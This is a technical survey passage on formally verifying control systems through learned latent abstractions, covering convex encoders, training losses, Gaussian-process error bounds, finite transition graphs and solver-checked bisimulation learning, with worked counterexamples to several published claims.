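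Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove a theorem of the kind Reed and colleagues need. It requires that no hidden layer be wider than the one before it, that all weight matrices have full rank, and that the activation be continuous, strictly increasing and able to take every real value. Under these conditions, the inputs that map into any connected open set of latent values form a connected set, and the same argument works for single latent values. This holds because each layer either keeps the number of dimensions or drops some by a linear projection, and in both cases the points that map into a connected set also form a connected set.

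The robot's encoder fails the width condition because its first layer expands 26 variables to 1,024, and it fails the last activation condition because softplus takes only positive values. Nguyen and colleagues also trained small classifiers on points in the plane. With two hidden units, the region assigned to a class stayed connected, as the theorem requires, but with three it could split.

Leaky ReLU, which scales negative inputs down instead of replacing them with zero, satisfies the theorem and is also convex. An input-convex encoder that uses it could therefore have provably connected fibers as long as no layer had more than 26 units, although the boundary of the domain could still split those fibers into separate pieces.

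### What depends on connected fibers

The latent labels don't need connected fibers, because the rule for assigning them covers every state with a given latent value, however many pieces the fiber has. Folding may leave fewer latent values with a goal label, but it can't make a label false. The sampling method of Lew and colleagues doesn't need connected fibers either.

The model of the latent motion loses only precision. Reed and colleagues use set-valued regression, which predicts a connected set of successors for each latent value. They remark that the method still works when the true successors form several pieces, because the prediction also covers the gaps. For instance, if a fiber's states moved only to latent values near 0.2 or 0.8, the model would also allow 0.5. An obstacle at 0.5 could then prevent a proof, but the verification would not miss any unsafe trajectory.

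An encoder doesn't always map convex regions to convex regions, even if each of its coordinates is convex, although the first version of Reed and colleagues' paper states that theirs does. The claim holds with one latent coordinate, where the image of a convex region is an interval. With two, it can fail. For example, (x1, x2) ↦ (x1, x1² + 0.1·x2) maps the rectangle with x1 from −1 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 1 to a thin curved band, and the convex hull of the encoded points fills in the hollow above the band. The hull of the encoded goal samples can therefore extend outside the goal's image, although the paper claims that it lies inside. The labels are still sound, because the method cuts away the images of all states outside the goal.

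The rank condition has a proven benefit for mapping regions, although it doesn't ensure connected fibers. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, consider a region with a smooth boundary and sample only that boundary. If every boundary point lies within δ of a sample and the encoder is a submersion, the hull of the encoded samples is off by at most

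½(L/r + H)δ².

Here L and H are the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and of its derivative, and r is the radius of a ball that can roll along the boundary on both sides. With L = H = r = 1 and δ = 0.1, the error bound falls from the basic Lδ = 0.1 to 0.01. A box has sharp corners, so one would have to enlarge it slightly to round them off.

### Decoding latent values

Decoding means finding the states that the encoder E maps to a latent value z. Reed and colleagues do this by searching the domain for the state x that minimizes ‖E(x) − z‖. This problem need not be convex, although they say it is and conclude that it can be solved exactly and efficiently. The minimizers of a convex function always form a convex set, but for E(x) = s(x) + s(−x) and z = 1.627, the minimizers are 1 and −1, and their midpoint 0 is not a minimizer. A search that follows the slope and starts at 0 gets stuck there,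 because the slope is zero. Even if the fibers are connected, the problem can still be nonconvex, because a curved fiber isn't a convex set.

Amos and colleagues avoid the difficulty because they minimize the network's output rather than its distance from a target. An upper bound on a convex output is a convex constraint, but a lower bound generally isn't. An encoded state lands in a latent cell only if every coordinate satisfies both an upper and a lower bound.

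A state returned by the search is still easy to check, because any state that encodes to the cell belongs to the cell's fibers. But a failed search doesn't prove that the cell is empty. Reed and colleagues start their searches from the trained decoder's output, which should make failures rarer.

They also want to describe the whole set of states behind a cell by finding some of its states and drawing an inflated hull around them. This relies on connected fibers, because samples from one piece of a disconnected set may not reveal the other pieces. Even with connected fibers, an inflated hull is the wrong kind of approximation for reporting verified starting states, because it may contain states from other cells, for which nobody has proved anything. An under-approximation is safe, and Reed and colleagues mention PREMAP, a program that computes one as a union of polytopes. Checking a single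 starting state requires neither connected fibers nor an approximation of the whole set.

### Five training losses

Reed and colleagues train three networks together: the encoder E, a decoder D and a network that predicts the latent motion. For each latent value z, the last of these outputs a ball with center c(z) and radius ρ(z), which should contain the possible successors. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five losses:

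1. The motion loss is the distance by which the encoded next state falls outside the predicted ball, max{0, ‖E(f(x)) − c(E(x))‖ − ρ(E(x))}.
2. The size loss is the radius ρ(E(x)). Without it, an enormous ball would satisfy the motion loss.
3. The reconstruction loss is ‖x − D(E(x))‖, the distance between a state and its decoded version.
4. The variational loss treats the encoder's output as a probability distribution. It rewards likely reconstructions and penalizes distributions that differ from a fixed reference distribution. After training, the encoder has to work as an ordinary deterministic function.
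5. The distance loss compares two states x and x′. It is the difference between their distance in the original space and their distance in the latent space, where both distances may weight the coordinates differently.

The first two losses conflict. In the two-variable system with the encoder x1 + x2, states with latent value 1 move to latent values from 0.5 to 0.8. A ball with center 0.65 and radius 0.15 covers them all. If the states are evenly spread along the fiber and the motion loss has ten times the weight of the size loss, the radius that minimizes the average loss is 0.135, which leaves out the outermost tenth of the successors. With equal weights, the best radius is zero. A well-trained ball can therefore miss real successors, and Reed and colleagues state that neither the ball network nor the decoder has any guarantee. They discard the ball network after training and fit a separate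 model with error bounds.

In the first version of the paper, training the robot's encoder on 10,000 sample pairs took 515 seconds, less than the 681 seconds needed to build the initial abstraction.

### Collapse

A constant encoder, which sends every state to the same point, gets a perfect score on the first two losses because all successors lie exactly where the network predicts, in a ball of radius zero. But every latent label would have to hold for the entire domain, so we can't prove anything useful with such an encoder.

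The reconstruction loss penalizes a constant encoder, but it doesn't fix the scale of the latent space. With the encoder x1 + x2 and states drawn uniformly from the unit square, the smallest balls that cover all successors have an average radius of 0.1, and the best reconstruction is off by 0.24 on average. Multiplying the encoder by 0.01 cuts the average radius to 0.001 but leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, because the decoder can undo the scaling. The total loss drops even though every fiber is unchanged and verification is no easier.

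The distance loss fixes the scale, because shrinking the latent space makes latent distances too short. It also discourages folding, which brings distant states together. The full-rank constraint is much weaker. The map (x1, x2) ↦ (x1 + x2, x1 + 1.001·x2) has full rank, but it squeezes the unit square into a sliver that is almost a line.

Reed and colleagues tested twelve combinations of the losses and trained each with two random seeds. In some of the 24 runs, the latent domain was wide enough to divide into a useful grid, but in others it collapsed to a point or a line. It collapsed in all six runs that included the variational loss but not the distance loss, even though the first version of the paper recommends both losses as protection against collapse. A likely reason is that the penalty in the variational loss is smallest when every state has the same latent distribution. If that penalty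 outweighs the benefit of accurate reconstruction, training favors an encoder whose output doesn't depend on its input.

The ablation supports including the distance loss, but two seeds per setting is a small sample. None of the twelve settings used all five losses, so the ablation doesn't test the full objective that the paper proposes. It also shows why the latent domain needs direct inspection, since a run can reach a low total loss when a collapse makes its losses easy to satisfy. Totals from settings with different losses also aren't comparable.

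None of the five losses refers to the goal or the unsafe regions. An encoder could score well on all of them and still merge safe and unsafe states near an obstacle's edge, unless another loss trains it to predict how safe each state is.

### The cost of convexity

In principle, input-convex networks can approximate every convex function on a closed, bounded and convex domain, although *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes* (2026) cautions that this may take many parameters. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, note that the standard construction uses one neuron per layer and as many layers as the function has flat pieces. They also prove that an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers of two neurons each can compute a convex function that no input-convex network of the same size can. With a single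 hidden layer, input-convex networks can compute every convex function that ordinary ReLU networks of the same size can.

Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, prove that an input-convex ReLU network needs depth n − 1 to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly. Finding the largest of the robot's 24 range readings would therefore require depth 23. They also show that for every k, some ReLU network of depth 2 and size proportional to k² computes a function that no input-convex network of depth k can compute exactly. These results concern exact computation with ReLU, and an approximation is often enough for an encoder.

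The restricted encoder cannot represent nonconvex functions at any size. A convex latent coordinate that is below a threshold on two separate obstacles is also below that threshold on every straight line between them, so no single coordinate can be low on both obstacles and high on the floor in between. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that convexity limits what the latent space can express.

The restriction seems to have done little harm in the robot experiment. Linear functions are convex, so the encoder can copy the robot's two position coordinates, and the latent space it learned looks like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. A system whose useful summary is strongly curved would be a harder test, and none of the published experiments compares the convex encoder with an unrestricted one of the same size on such a system.

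### Encoders that are already trained

Many encoders come from systems already trained for another purpose, and adding these constraints afterwards changes the encoder. Gagneux and colleagues note that setting the negative weights after the first layer to zero makes a ReLU network convex. But this changes what the network computes, for example by turning r(x) − r(x − 1), which levels off at 1, into r(x), which keeps growing. The network would need retraining, and anything that relies on its old latent values would have to change too.

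One can instead test whether an existing encoder has the desired properties. Gagneux and colleagues check exactly whether a small ReLU network is convex by looking for a violation wherever two flat pieces meet. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, measure folding by tracking which neurons are active along a straight line between two inputs. Their measure can reveal folding along the tested lines, but it can't rule out folding elsewhere.

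An encoder that fails these tests can still support a sound proof. Sampling or bound propagation can map its regions, and set-valued regression can cover successors that fall into several pieces. The proof requires a valid Lipschitz constant or another bound on the encoder's outputs, and a valid error bound for the latent motion. Folding makes the abstraction coarser, so more starting states may remain unverified.

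## Building and checking a finite model of the latent dynamics

Labels specify which latent values are safe and which are in the goal. Verification also requires a model of how the latent value changes from one step to the next. Reed and colleagues learn this model from data, turn it into a finite graph and search for starting cells from which every path meets the specification. The graph search is exact, but the error bound for the learned model depends on assumptions that are hard to check and sometimes false.

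### One latent value, several successors

To find where a latent value z can go in one step, take its fiber, move every state in it and encode the results:

g(z) = {E(f(x)) : E(x) = z}.

Reed and colleagues call this map the latent inclusion dynamics and write z(k+1) ∈ g(z(k)), because one latent value may have many successors.

In the two-variable system, for z up to 1, the fiber of z consists of the states (z − x2, x2) with x2 from 0 to z. One step later, their latent values are 0.5(z − x2) + 0.8·x2 = 0.5z + 0.3·x2, so g(z) = [0.5z, 0.8z]. For z above 1, the edges of the unit square shorten the fiber, and g(z) = [0.8z − 0.3, 0.5z + 0.3].

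This proves the reach-avoid specification for every initial state with a latent value below 0.8. Each step multiplies the value by at most 0.8, so it never enters the latent unsafe region [0.8, 1.2]. After seven steps it is below 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, which is inside the latent goal [0, 0.2].

The state (0.95, 0.95) is safe, but this remains unproved. Its trajectory passes through (0.475, 0.76) and (0.2375, 0.608), avoids the unsafe square and reaches the goal at step 7. But the latent values of these three states are 1.9, 1.235 and 0.8455, and unsafe states such as (0.42, 0.4255) also have the latent value 0.8455.

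The inclusion also allows paths that no trajectory follows, such as one where the latent value goes from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.4. Only the state (1, 0) gives the first move, and it lands on (0.5, 0), whose next latent value is 0.25. Moving from 0.5 to 0.4 requires the state (0, 0.5), so the path switches from (0.5, 0) to another state on the same fiber. As with a coarse grid, such paths can only prevent proofs.

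The number of successors of a latent value depends on how much the encoder discards. In an example from Reed and colleagues, x moves to x + y and y moves to 0.1x − y, and the encoder is again the sum, so the next latent value is 1.1x. If x and y can be any real numbers, every fiber contains states with every value of x, and the present latent value does not constrain the next one. At the other extreme, g(z) is a single point if all states on a fiber have successors with the same latent value. A two-dimensional latent space can achieve this for the robot in a fixed room, because the robot's position determines everything else.

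### Learning a set-valued map

Since f is unknown, g has to come from samples, which are pairs of an encoded state and its encoded successor. Reed and colleagues use Gaussian-process regression, a method that predicts an unknown function from samples and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It relies on a kernel k(a, b), a function that expresses how similar the outputs at inputs a and b are likely to be. The common squared exponential kernel is exp(−‖a − b‖²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. With exact samples, the prediction μ and uncertainty σ at an input a are

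μ(a) = k(a)ᵀK⁻¹y, σ(a)² = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀK⁻¹k(a).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the sample inputs, k(a) is the list of kernel values between a and those inputs, and y is the list of sampled outputs. The uncertainty σ shrinks quickly near data. With ℓ = 1 and one input variable, a single sample at a distance of 0.1 gives σ ≈ 0.1, while two samples, one on each side at that distance, give σ ≈ 0.007.

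A proof needs a worst-case bound on the prediction error. This bound comes from the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains weighted sums of kernel functions and their limits. Each function in the space has a norm, which tends to be large for functions that vary rapidly. If the true function is in the space and its norm is at most B, the prediction error is at most B·σ for every input. Reed and colleagues take this bound from their earlier paper *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024), which also covers samples with bounded noise.

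Ordinary regression predicts one successor per latent value. In the two-variable system, with states spread evenly over the square, it would learn roughly 0.65z, the average successor, and miss the rest of the interval. The Inclusion GP, as Reed and colleagues call their extension, adds an unobserved coordinate c. For each fixed c, the successor G(z, c) is an ordinary function of z, and as c runs through its range, the values G(z, c) cover the whole set g(z). For z up to 1 in the two-variable system, one can use c = x2/z, which gives

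G(z, c) = (0.5 + 0.3c)z, with c from 0 to 1.

The samples don't include c, so training has to choose a value of c for each one. It picks values that make the extended samples fit an ordinary function well. To predict the successors of z, the method then lets c run through its entire range. For each latent coordinate this gives

g(z) ⊆ [min μ(z, c) − ε(z), max μ(z, c) + ε(z)],

where the minimum and maximum are over c, and ε(z) is the largest value of B·σ(z, c). The proof is short. The error bound holds for each c separately, and together the functions for all c make up g.

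One extra coordinate is not always enough. If the successors of a latent value fill an area, a smooth function of c can't cover them, because its values trace a smooth curve, which has no area. This problem should not arise in the three test systems. The first two have three independent variables and two latent coordinates, so a typical fiber and its set of successors are both curves. The robot's fibers typically consist of isolated states, as noted earlier.

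### From the learned map to a graph

The next step turns the Inclusion GP into a nondeterministic transition system, a finite graph in which a cell may have arrows to several others:

1. Divide the latent domain into rectangular cells, and add one extra graph state for everything outside it.
2. Label the cells with the latent regions found earlier.
3. Split the range of c into pieces. For each cell and each piece, compute a box that contains all predictions μ(z, c).
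4. Enlarge the box in each direction by the largest error bound for that cell and piece.
5. Draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that the enlarged box touches, and to the outside state if the box extends beyond the latent domain.
6. Give the outside state a single arrow, to itself.

The last step makes the outside state absorbing, so a path that leaves the domain cannot return and reach the goal. Splitting the range of c makes the boxes tighter. If the successors lie along the diagonal of a unit square, one box around them has area 1, while ten equal boxes have a total area of 0.1.

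This construction builds on *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022), which puts the grid in the original state space. Its measurements are noisy and its error bound holds only with a certain probability, so each arrow carries an interval of probabilities. With exact samples and a worst-case bound, an arrow is either present or absent.

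For the two-variable system, 50 cells of width 0.04 are enough. Suppose each cell includes its lower end but not its upper end, and the error is zero. Then the cell from 0.2 to 0.24 has the image [0.1, 0.192), which lies in the goal. The cells between 0.24 and 0.8 have arrows only to lower cells, so every path from them ends in the goal.

The same graph works with any error below 0.008. With an error of 0.01, the enlarged image of the cell from 0.2 to 0.24 reaches 0.202, so the cell gets an arrow to itself, which blocks the proof. With cells of width 0.1, this happens even if the error is zero.

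### The correctness theorem and the three answers

Reed and colleagues prove that the graph is a sound abstraction. The labels already meet their condition, so they only need to show that the arrows include every true transition. The next latent value of any trajectory belongs to g(z) by definition, and the enlarged boxes cover g(z), so the graph has an arrow to the cell containing that value. Soundness then follows from the general theorem about simulation relations.

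For a reach-avoid specification, a model checker can start with the set of goal cells and work backward, repeatedly adding any safe cell whose arrows all lead into the set. When it can add no more, the result is the "yes" set. A second search adds a safe cell if at least one of its arrows leads into the set. Cells that this search never reaches have no path that satisfies the specification, so they form the "no" set. All remaining cells are unknown.

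With exact latent motion, the two-variable system gives these answers:

| Latent value | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | yes | every path reaches the goal safely |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | no | labeled unsafe |
| between 1.2 and 1.375 | unknown | some successors are below 0.8, others unsafe |
| 1.375 to 1.8 | no | all successors lie between 0.8 and 1.2 |
| above 1.8 | unknown | some paths avoid the unsafe region, others enter it |

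The specification can hold from a state even when its latent value gets a "no". For example, the value 1.5 gets a "no", but its fiber contains the safe start (0.6, 0.9). The "no" values correspond to about 54% of the unit square, and the specification holds from about 84% of those states. Reed and colleagues saw the same effect in the six-variable simulations described earlier, where about 60% of the trajectories from the "no" set were safe.

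The labels cause this because one unsafe state makes its entire fiber count as unsafe. Showing that a state actually violates φ requires proving ¬φ with labels that are true of every state in a fiber. Under such labels, no latent value in the two-variable system is labeled "unsafe", so one can't refute the specification anywhere in the latent space.

A finer grid can sometimes resolve unknown cells. Reed and colleagues split the unknown cells that have an arrow to a "yes" or "no" cell, recompute the arrows and check again. Smaller cells reduce the error from the grid, but they don't separate states that share a latent value.

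### What the error bound assumes

Reed and colleagues give δ, which sets the confidence in the sampled regions, as 10⁻⁵ in the main text of their 2026 revision but as 10⁻⁴ in the appendix. For ten sampled regions, using the appendix value lowers the combined confidence from 99.99% to 99.9%. This discrepancy matters much less than the assumptions about the latent motion, which the confidence figure does not account for.

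One of these assumptions is that G belongs to the kernel's function space. Reed and colleagues note that the space of the squared exponential kernel is dense in the continuous functions, meaning that it contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. But *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), which examines the same assumption in another setting, stresses that membership is a much stricter condition. A function may even belong to the space for one length scale but not for another, and Reed and colleagues fit the kernel's parameters to data.

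Even a sloping straight line is outside the squared exponential kernel's space. Every function in the space on an interval extends to an analytic function on the whole number line whose square has a finite integral. The only analytic extension of a line segment is the full line, and the integral of its square is infinite. Functions in the space can approximate the line arbitrarily closely, but their norms grow without limit as the approximation improves. The map G(z, c) = (0.5 + 0.3c)z therefore has no finite B with this kernel.

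Reed and colleagues use a deep kernel, which passes (z, c) through a neural network and then compares the outputs. Its function space may contain the straight line, but the network also restricts which functions the space can contain. In the December 2025 version of the paper, the network maps three numbers (two latent coordinates and c) to two. Any continuous map from three dimensions to two sends some different inputs to the same output, and every function in the kernel's space has equal values at those inputs. The true G can therefore belong to the space only if it also has equal values wherever the trained network merges inputs, and nothing in the training ensures this.

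Even for a function in the space, finding B is difficult. Reed and colleagues say that a Lipschitz constant is enough and refer to the work of Jackson and colleagues, who state that the norm of a function is at most

(largest absolute value of the function) / (square root of the smallest kernel value).

This formula is false. Take the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2) on the interval from 0 to 1 and the function

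v(a) = exp(−a²/2) − exp(−(1 − a)²/2).

The largest absolute value of v is 0.393 and the smallest kernel value is 0.607, so the formula gives a bound of 0.51. But v is the difference of two kernel functions, so its norm is √(2 − 2·0.607) ≈ 0.89, which exceeds the bound. A Lipschitz constant doesn't bound the norm either. A ripple with frequency n and height 1/n has a slope of at most about 1 for every n, but its norm grows without limit as n increases.

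In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain that reasonable prior knowledge generally gives no upper bound on the norm, and that finite data directly give only a lower bound. They propose to estimate the norm by fitting a curve to the lower bounds from increasingly dense samples. Their method needs exact function values at chosen inputs, and they exclude the squared exponential kernel, partly because its function space is rather small. Exact function values aren't available for the Inclusion GP in any case, because nobody observes c.

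*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tests the common shortcut of assuming that the error never exceeds 2σ, instead of using the proven bound. The experiment used 100 random functions, each with a norm of 10, and 10,000 sets of noisy samples per function. On average, the true function left the 2σ band for at least one input in 27% of the runs. In a latent graph, an error bound that is too small can remove arrows and produce false proofs.

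The choice of c creates a separate problem. Suppose the samples from the two-variable system contain only successors between 0.55z and 0.75z. The function (0.55 + 0.2c)z fits them, so the model may learn it instead of (0.5 + 0.3c)z. The error bound then limits the distance to the wrong function, and the true successors near 0.5z and 0.8z can fall outside the prediction. Reed and colleagues assume in their proof that the learned values of c match a family of functions that covers all of g.

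The robot's range readings jump, which also violates the assumption that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they verify a family of continuous functions that includes the jumps. Such a family could exist, since a connected set of successors can span both sides of a jump. But to apply the error bound, they would still have to prove that this family belongs to the kernel's space and supply a value for B.

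When a Lipschitz constant is available, a simpler method needs neither B nor c. It samples the original states so densely that every state is within a distance r of a sample. For each cell, it takes the samples whose latent values are in or near the cell, encodes their successors and inflates the result to allow for the states between samples. In the two-variable system, about 41,000 evenly spaced samples would keep the combined error small enough for the 50-cell proof. The number of samples grows quickly with the number of independent variables, but it need not grow with the number of sensor readings. However, estimating a Lipschitz constant from data is also difficult, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) compares the difficulties to those of estimating the norm.

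### Three test systems

Reed and colleagues tested their method on systems with 3, 6 and 26 variables and reduced each to two latent coordinates. Their 2026 revision reports these shares of the latent volume as proved:

| System | Independent variables | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, no obstacle | 3 | about 100% |
| 6 variables, no obstacle | 3 | about 100% |
| 6 variables, one obstacle | 3 | 47% |
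| 26-variable robot among obstacles | 2 | 48% |

The three-variable system starts in a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1, and the goal is a smaller cube with coordinates from −0.2 to 0.2. Each step rotates the first two variables by an angle that depends on the third and shrinks all three by 30%. Every trajectory therefore stays inside the larger cube and reaches the goal within six steps, so the correct answer is 100%. The method produces this answer even though the encoder discards one dimension. In the December 2025 version, training used 10,000 samples and prediction used 1,000. Training and region mapping took 188 seconds, building the graph took 564 seconds, and the model check took less than one second.

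The six-variable system adds three quantities that are sines and cosines of the existing variables or of the rotation angle. The encoder was trained on 15,000 samples and the kernel on 10,000, and 1,000 samples were used for prediction. Without an obstacle, every initial state again meets the specification.

In the December 2025 version, the obstacle is a box that takes up 0.75% of the cube. Each step multiplies volumes by 0.343, so the states that enter the box one step later fill at most 2.2% of the cube, and those that enter it two steps later fill at most 6.4%. Starts that need three steps must lie near the vertical edges of the cube and add at most 2.5%, and no start needs more. At least 88% of all starts therefore meet the specification, while the method proves the specification for 47% of the latent volume. The two percentages measure different spaces, but a gap this large suggests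 that the method leaves many safe starts unproved.

For the robot, whose range readings go up to 5 units, the kernel used 30,000 samples and the predictions used 1,000. In the December 2025 version, fitting the kernel took 67 seconds and ten rounds of grid refinement took two hours, most of which went into bounding the outputs of the Inclusion GP. The boundary of the unproved area corresponds to places where the range readings jump. One latent cell there contained the starting points of both safe and unsafe trajectories, so no sound method could have labeled it "yes" at that resolution.

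The December 2025 version also tested a longer requirement, □¬unsafe ∧ ◇goalA ∧ ◇goalB, under which the robot must visit two goals in any order and never enter an unsafe region. The controller had no memory, so it could not record which goal the robot had already visited. From one starting point, the robot spent much of a 60-second simulation circling in goal A. After five refinements, the method had proved success from most of the area where the robot could succeed.

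The coarse grid described earlier, which Reed and colleagues put on the original six-dimensional space, was slower than the latent grid, and the only states it proved would reach the goal were those already in it. But three of the six variables are redundant, and the method already uses the relations between them to sample feasible states. A grid over the three independent variables would be a stronger baseline. For the robot, a grid over its floor position in a known room would have two dimensions, as the latent grid does. The robot test shows that an encoder can find a useful two-dimensional description by itself, but not that verification would have been impossible without an encoder.

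### Topological analysis without a guarantee

In the earlier paper *MORALS*, Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) also build a graph in a learned latent space, but they don't claim to prove anything about the original system. They estimate regions of attraction, the sets of starting states from which a controller eventually brings a robot to a particular behavior. For example, a humanoid robot might end up standing or lying on the floor.

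The method trains an encoder, a decoder and a network that predicts a single latent successor. It then divides the latent space into square cells and applies the prediction network to the corners of each cell. It draws an arrow from the cell to every cell within Ld/2 of one of the results, where d is the cell's diagonal and L is meant to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. Since every point of a square is within d/2 of a corner, the arrows cover everything the network could predict from that cell.

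The analysis groups cells that can reach one another. Groups that a path can stay in forever become the nodes of a Morse graph, whose edges show which groups can lead to which others. A node with no outgoing edges contains an attractor, a set where nearby trajectories settle. *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (2025) gives the usual definition of a region of attraction in such a graph. A cell belongs to the region if, after some number of steps, every cell it could have reached is in the attractor's part of the graph. As with the "yes" set, the condition must hold for every path. Unlike reach-avoid verification, the method can find attractors that nobody specified in advance.

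The arrows cover the learned network, but not necessarily the encoded motion of the real robot. Vieira and colleagues give no bound on the error between the two, and their network can't give a latent state more than one successor. One of their examples replaces x1 with arctan(4x1) at each step and halves every other variable, so trajectories with positive x1 settle near 1.39 and those with negative x1 near −1.39. If the encoder were x1 + x2, the states (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.2) would go to different attractors but share a latent value, so a model with a single successor would have to assign both to the same attractor.

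Vieira and colleagues used a two-dimensional latent space and measured accuracy on test trajectories. In the table, precision is the share of predicted successes that succeed, and recall is the share of actual successes that the method identifies.

| System | State variables | Starts that succeed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 15–35% | 94% | 85% |
| Cart with a pole | 5 | 15–35% | 86% | 77% |
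| Humanoid standing up | 67 | 80–90% | 91% | 91% |
| Three-fingered hand pushing a cube | 96 | 80–90% | 90% | 97% |

The pendulum result is the most informative, because most starts fail and the method still picks out the successful ones well. For the humanoid, calling every start a success would do almost as well as the method. When the humanoid's latent space had three dimensions, the method did just that, returning the whole space as the region of attraction with 89% precision and 100% recall. On a harder task, in which the hand had to lift the cube, precision fell to 65% with 100% recall. The researchers restarted training runs that found fewer than two attractors, so the results exclude those runs.

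Vieira and colleagues state that their method does not give a conservative estimate of the true region of attraction, which they attribute to randomness in training the autoencoder. They also tested larger safety margins in the graph. For the humanoid, multiplying L by four cut recall from 91% to 48% but raised precision only from 91% to 92%. Larger margins compensate for the coarseness of the grid, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the encoder and the latent network.

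## Learning an abstraction and proving it correct with a solver

Reed and colleagues need an error bound for their latent model because they know the system only through samples. If the system's equations are known, a computer can check an abstraction against them for every state. The usual tool is an SMT solver, a program that takes a logical formula about numbers and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The solver is given a formula that describes a mistake in the abstraction, such as a missing transition. If the formula has no solution, the abstraction is correct. Any solution is a counterexample, which is added to the training data for the next attempt.

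Researchers call this cycle counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. A learner fits a candidate to a finite set of samples, and a verifier, here the solver, checks the candidate everywhere. The learner can use any heuristic, because the proof depends only on the verifier's final check.

### Bisimulation and stuttering

A simulation relation requires the model to match every move of the original system, and a bisimulation also requires the system to match every move of the model. If the model comes from dividing the system's states into classes, two states in the same class must have the same labels and be able to move into the same classes. The resulting model, called the quotient, satisfies exactly the same formulas as the system, so a failed check on the model is as reliable as a successful one. Clarke and colleagues found bisimulation too strict to allow much simplification.

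Consider a program whose state is an integer x. Each step replaces x by 2x − 6, and the program counts as done when x ≤ 0. From 5 it passes through 4 and 2 to −2, and from 3 it goes straight to 0. If it starts at 6 it stays there forever, and from any larger number x keeps growing. A bisimulation can't merge 3 and 5, because 3 reaches a finished state in one step and 5 doesn't.

Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Bisimulation Learning*, use a weaker notion, stutter-insensitive bisimulation. For any two states in a class, every path from one must have a counterpart from the other that visits the same classes in the same order, but the paths may spend different numbers of steps in each class. The numbers from 1 to 5 can now share a class, since all of them eventually lead to a finished state. The merger breaks formulas with the "next" operator:

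- ◯done is true at 3, which moves to 0.
- ◯done is false at 5, which moves to 4.

Formulas without "next", including reach-avoid specifications, keep their truth values. Two matching paths can be divided into blocks, one for each stay in a class, with the same labels block by block. If goal first becomes true in the third block of one path and clear holds throughout the first two, both paths satisfy clear U goal. For nested formulas, the argument works from the inside out. Starting a path later within a block doesn't change the order of the classes, so each subformula has the same truth value throughout the block.

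### A check by hand

A solver can't compare infinite paths directly, so the method needs a condition on single steps. In a deterministic system, it is enough to assign each class one successor class, possibly itself, and show that every state either moves into the successor class or stays in its own class and lowers its rank, a natural number computed from the state. Since a natural number can't decrease forever, the state must eventually move into the successor class.

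For the program above, let A contain the finished states. The learner has to find a threshold that divides the other states into two classes. Those below the threshold form B, which should lead to A, and the rest form C, which should lead only to itself. The rank in B is x. Suppose the training data contain a run from 2 that finishes and a run from 8 that keeps growing, and the learner puts the threshold halfway between 2 and 8, at 5, with 5 itself in C.

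The solver tests C by looking for an integer x ≥ 5 with 2x − 6 < 5. It finds x = 5, which moves to 4 and so leaves C. The learner adds 5 to the samples for B and moves the threshold to 6.5, halfway between 5 and 8. C now passes, because every x ≥ 7 moves to at least 8.

To test B, the solver looks for an x from 1 to 6 that doesn't reach A in one step and either enters C or fails to lower its rank. It finds x = 6, which stays at 6. The learner moves the threshold to 5.5, and the check succeeds:

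- If x ≤ 0, then 2x − 6 ≤ −6, so A leads to itself.
- If x is from 1 to 5, then 2x − 6 is at most 4 and smaller than x, so the state moves to A or lowers its rank within B.
- If x ≥ 6, then 2x − 6 ≥ 6, so C leads to itself.

The quotient has three states, covers infinitely many integers, and shows that the program finishes exactly when it starts at 5 or below. B has no arrow to itself, even though 5 moves to 4 within B, because the rank proves that every trajectory eventually leaves B. An ordinary grid would include that arrow and so allow a path that stays in B forever.

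### The classifier as an encoder

A classifier is an encoder whose latent space is a finite set of classes, and the states assigned to each class form a fiber. The solver tries to prove that all states in a fiber behave alike. For the two-variable system used earlier, it would reject the sum encoder x1 + x2 and could return the states (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9) as a counterexample, because they share a fiber but only the first later reaches the unsafe square.

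Four classes are enough for that system: the goal, the unsafe square, the rectangle of states that enter the unsafe square in one step, and all remaining states. The rectangle leads to the unsafe square, which leads to the remaining states, which lead to the goal. Outside the goal, the sum drops by more than 0.04 per step, so dividing it by 0.04 and rounding down gives a natural number that decreases at every step and can serve as a rank. The four-class quotient proves the reach-avoid specification for the 91% of the unit square where it holds, compared with 32% for the sum encoder.

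In the implementation by Abate and colleagues, the classifier is a decision tree. Its top nodes test the labels, so no class can mix states with different labels. The nodes below test linear inequalities, and the ranks are linear functions too. The learner is itself a solver that searches for coefficients that satisfy the condition on all samples. If none exist, the algorithm adds another layer of tests to the tree.

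### Systems with several possible moves

The first version of bisimulation learning, from 2024, handled only deterministic systems. The 2025 version allows each state a limited number of successors, such as when two programs run side by side and either may take the next step. Its rank r takes two states as input. For any two states s and t in the same class and any successor s′ of s, at least one of these must hold:

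- t has a successor in the same class as s′.
- s′ is still in the class of s, and r(s′, s′) < r(s, s).
- t has a successor t′ in its own class, and r(s′, t′) < r(s′, t).

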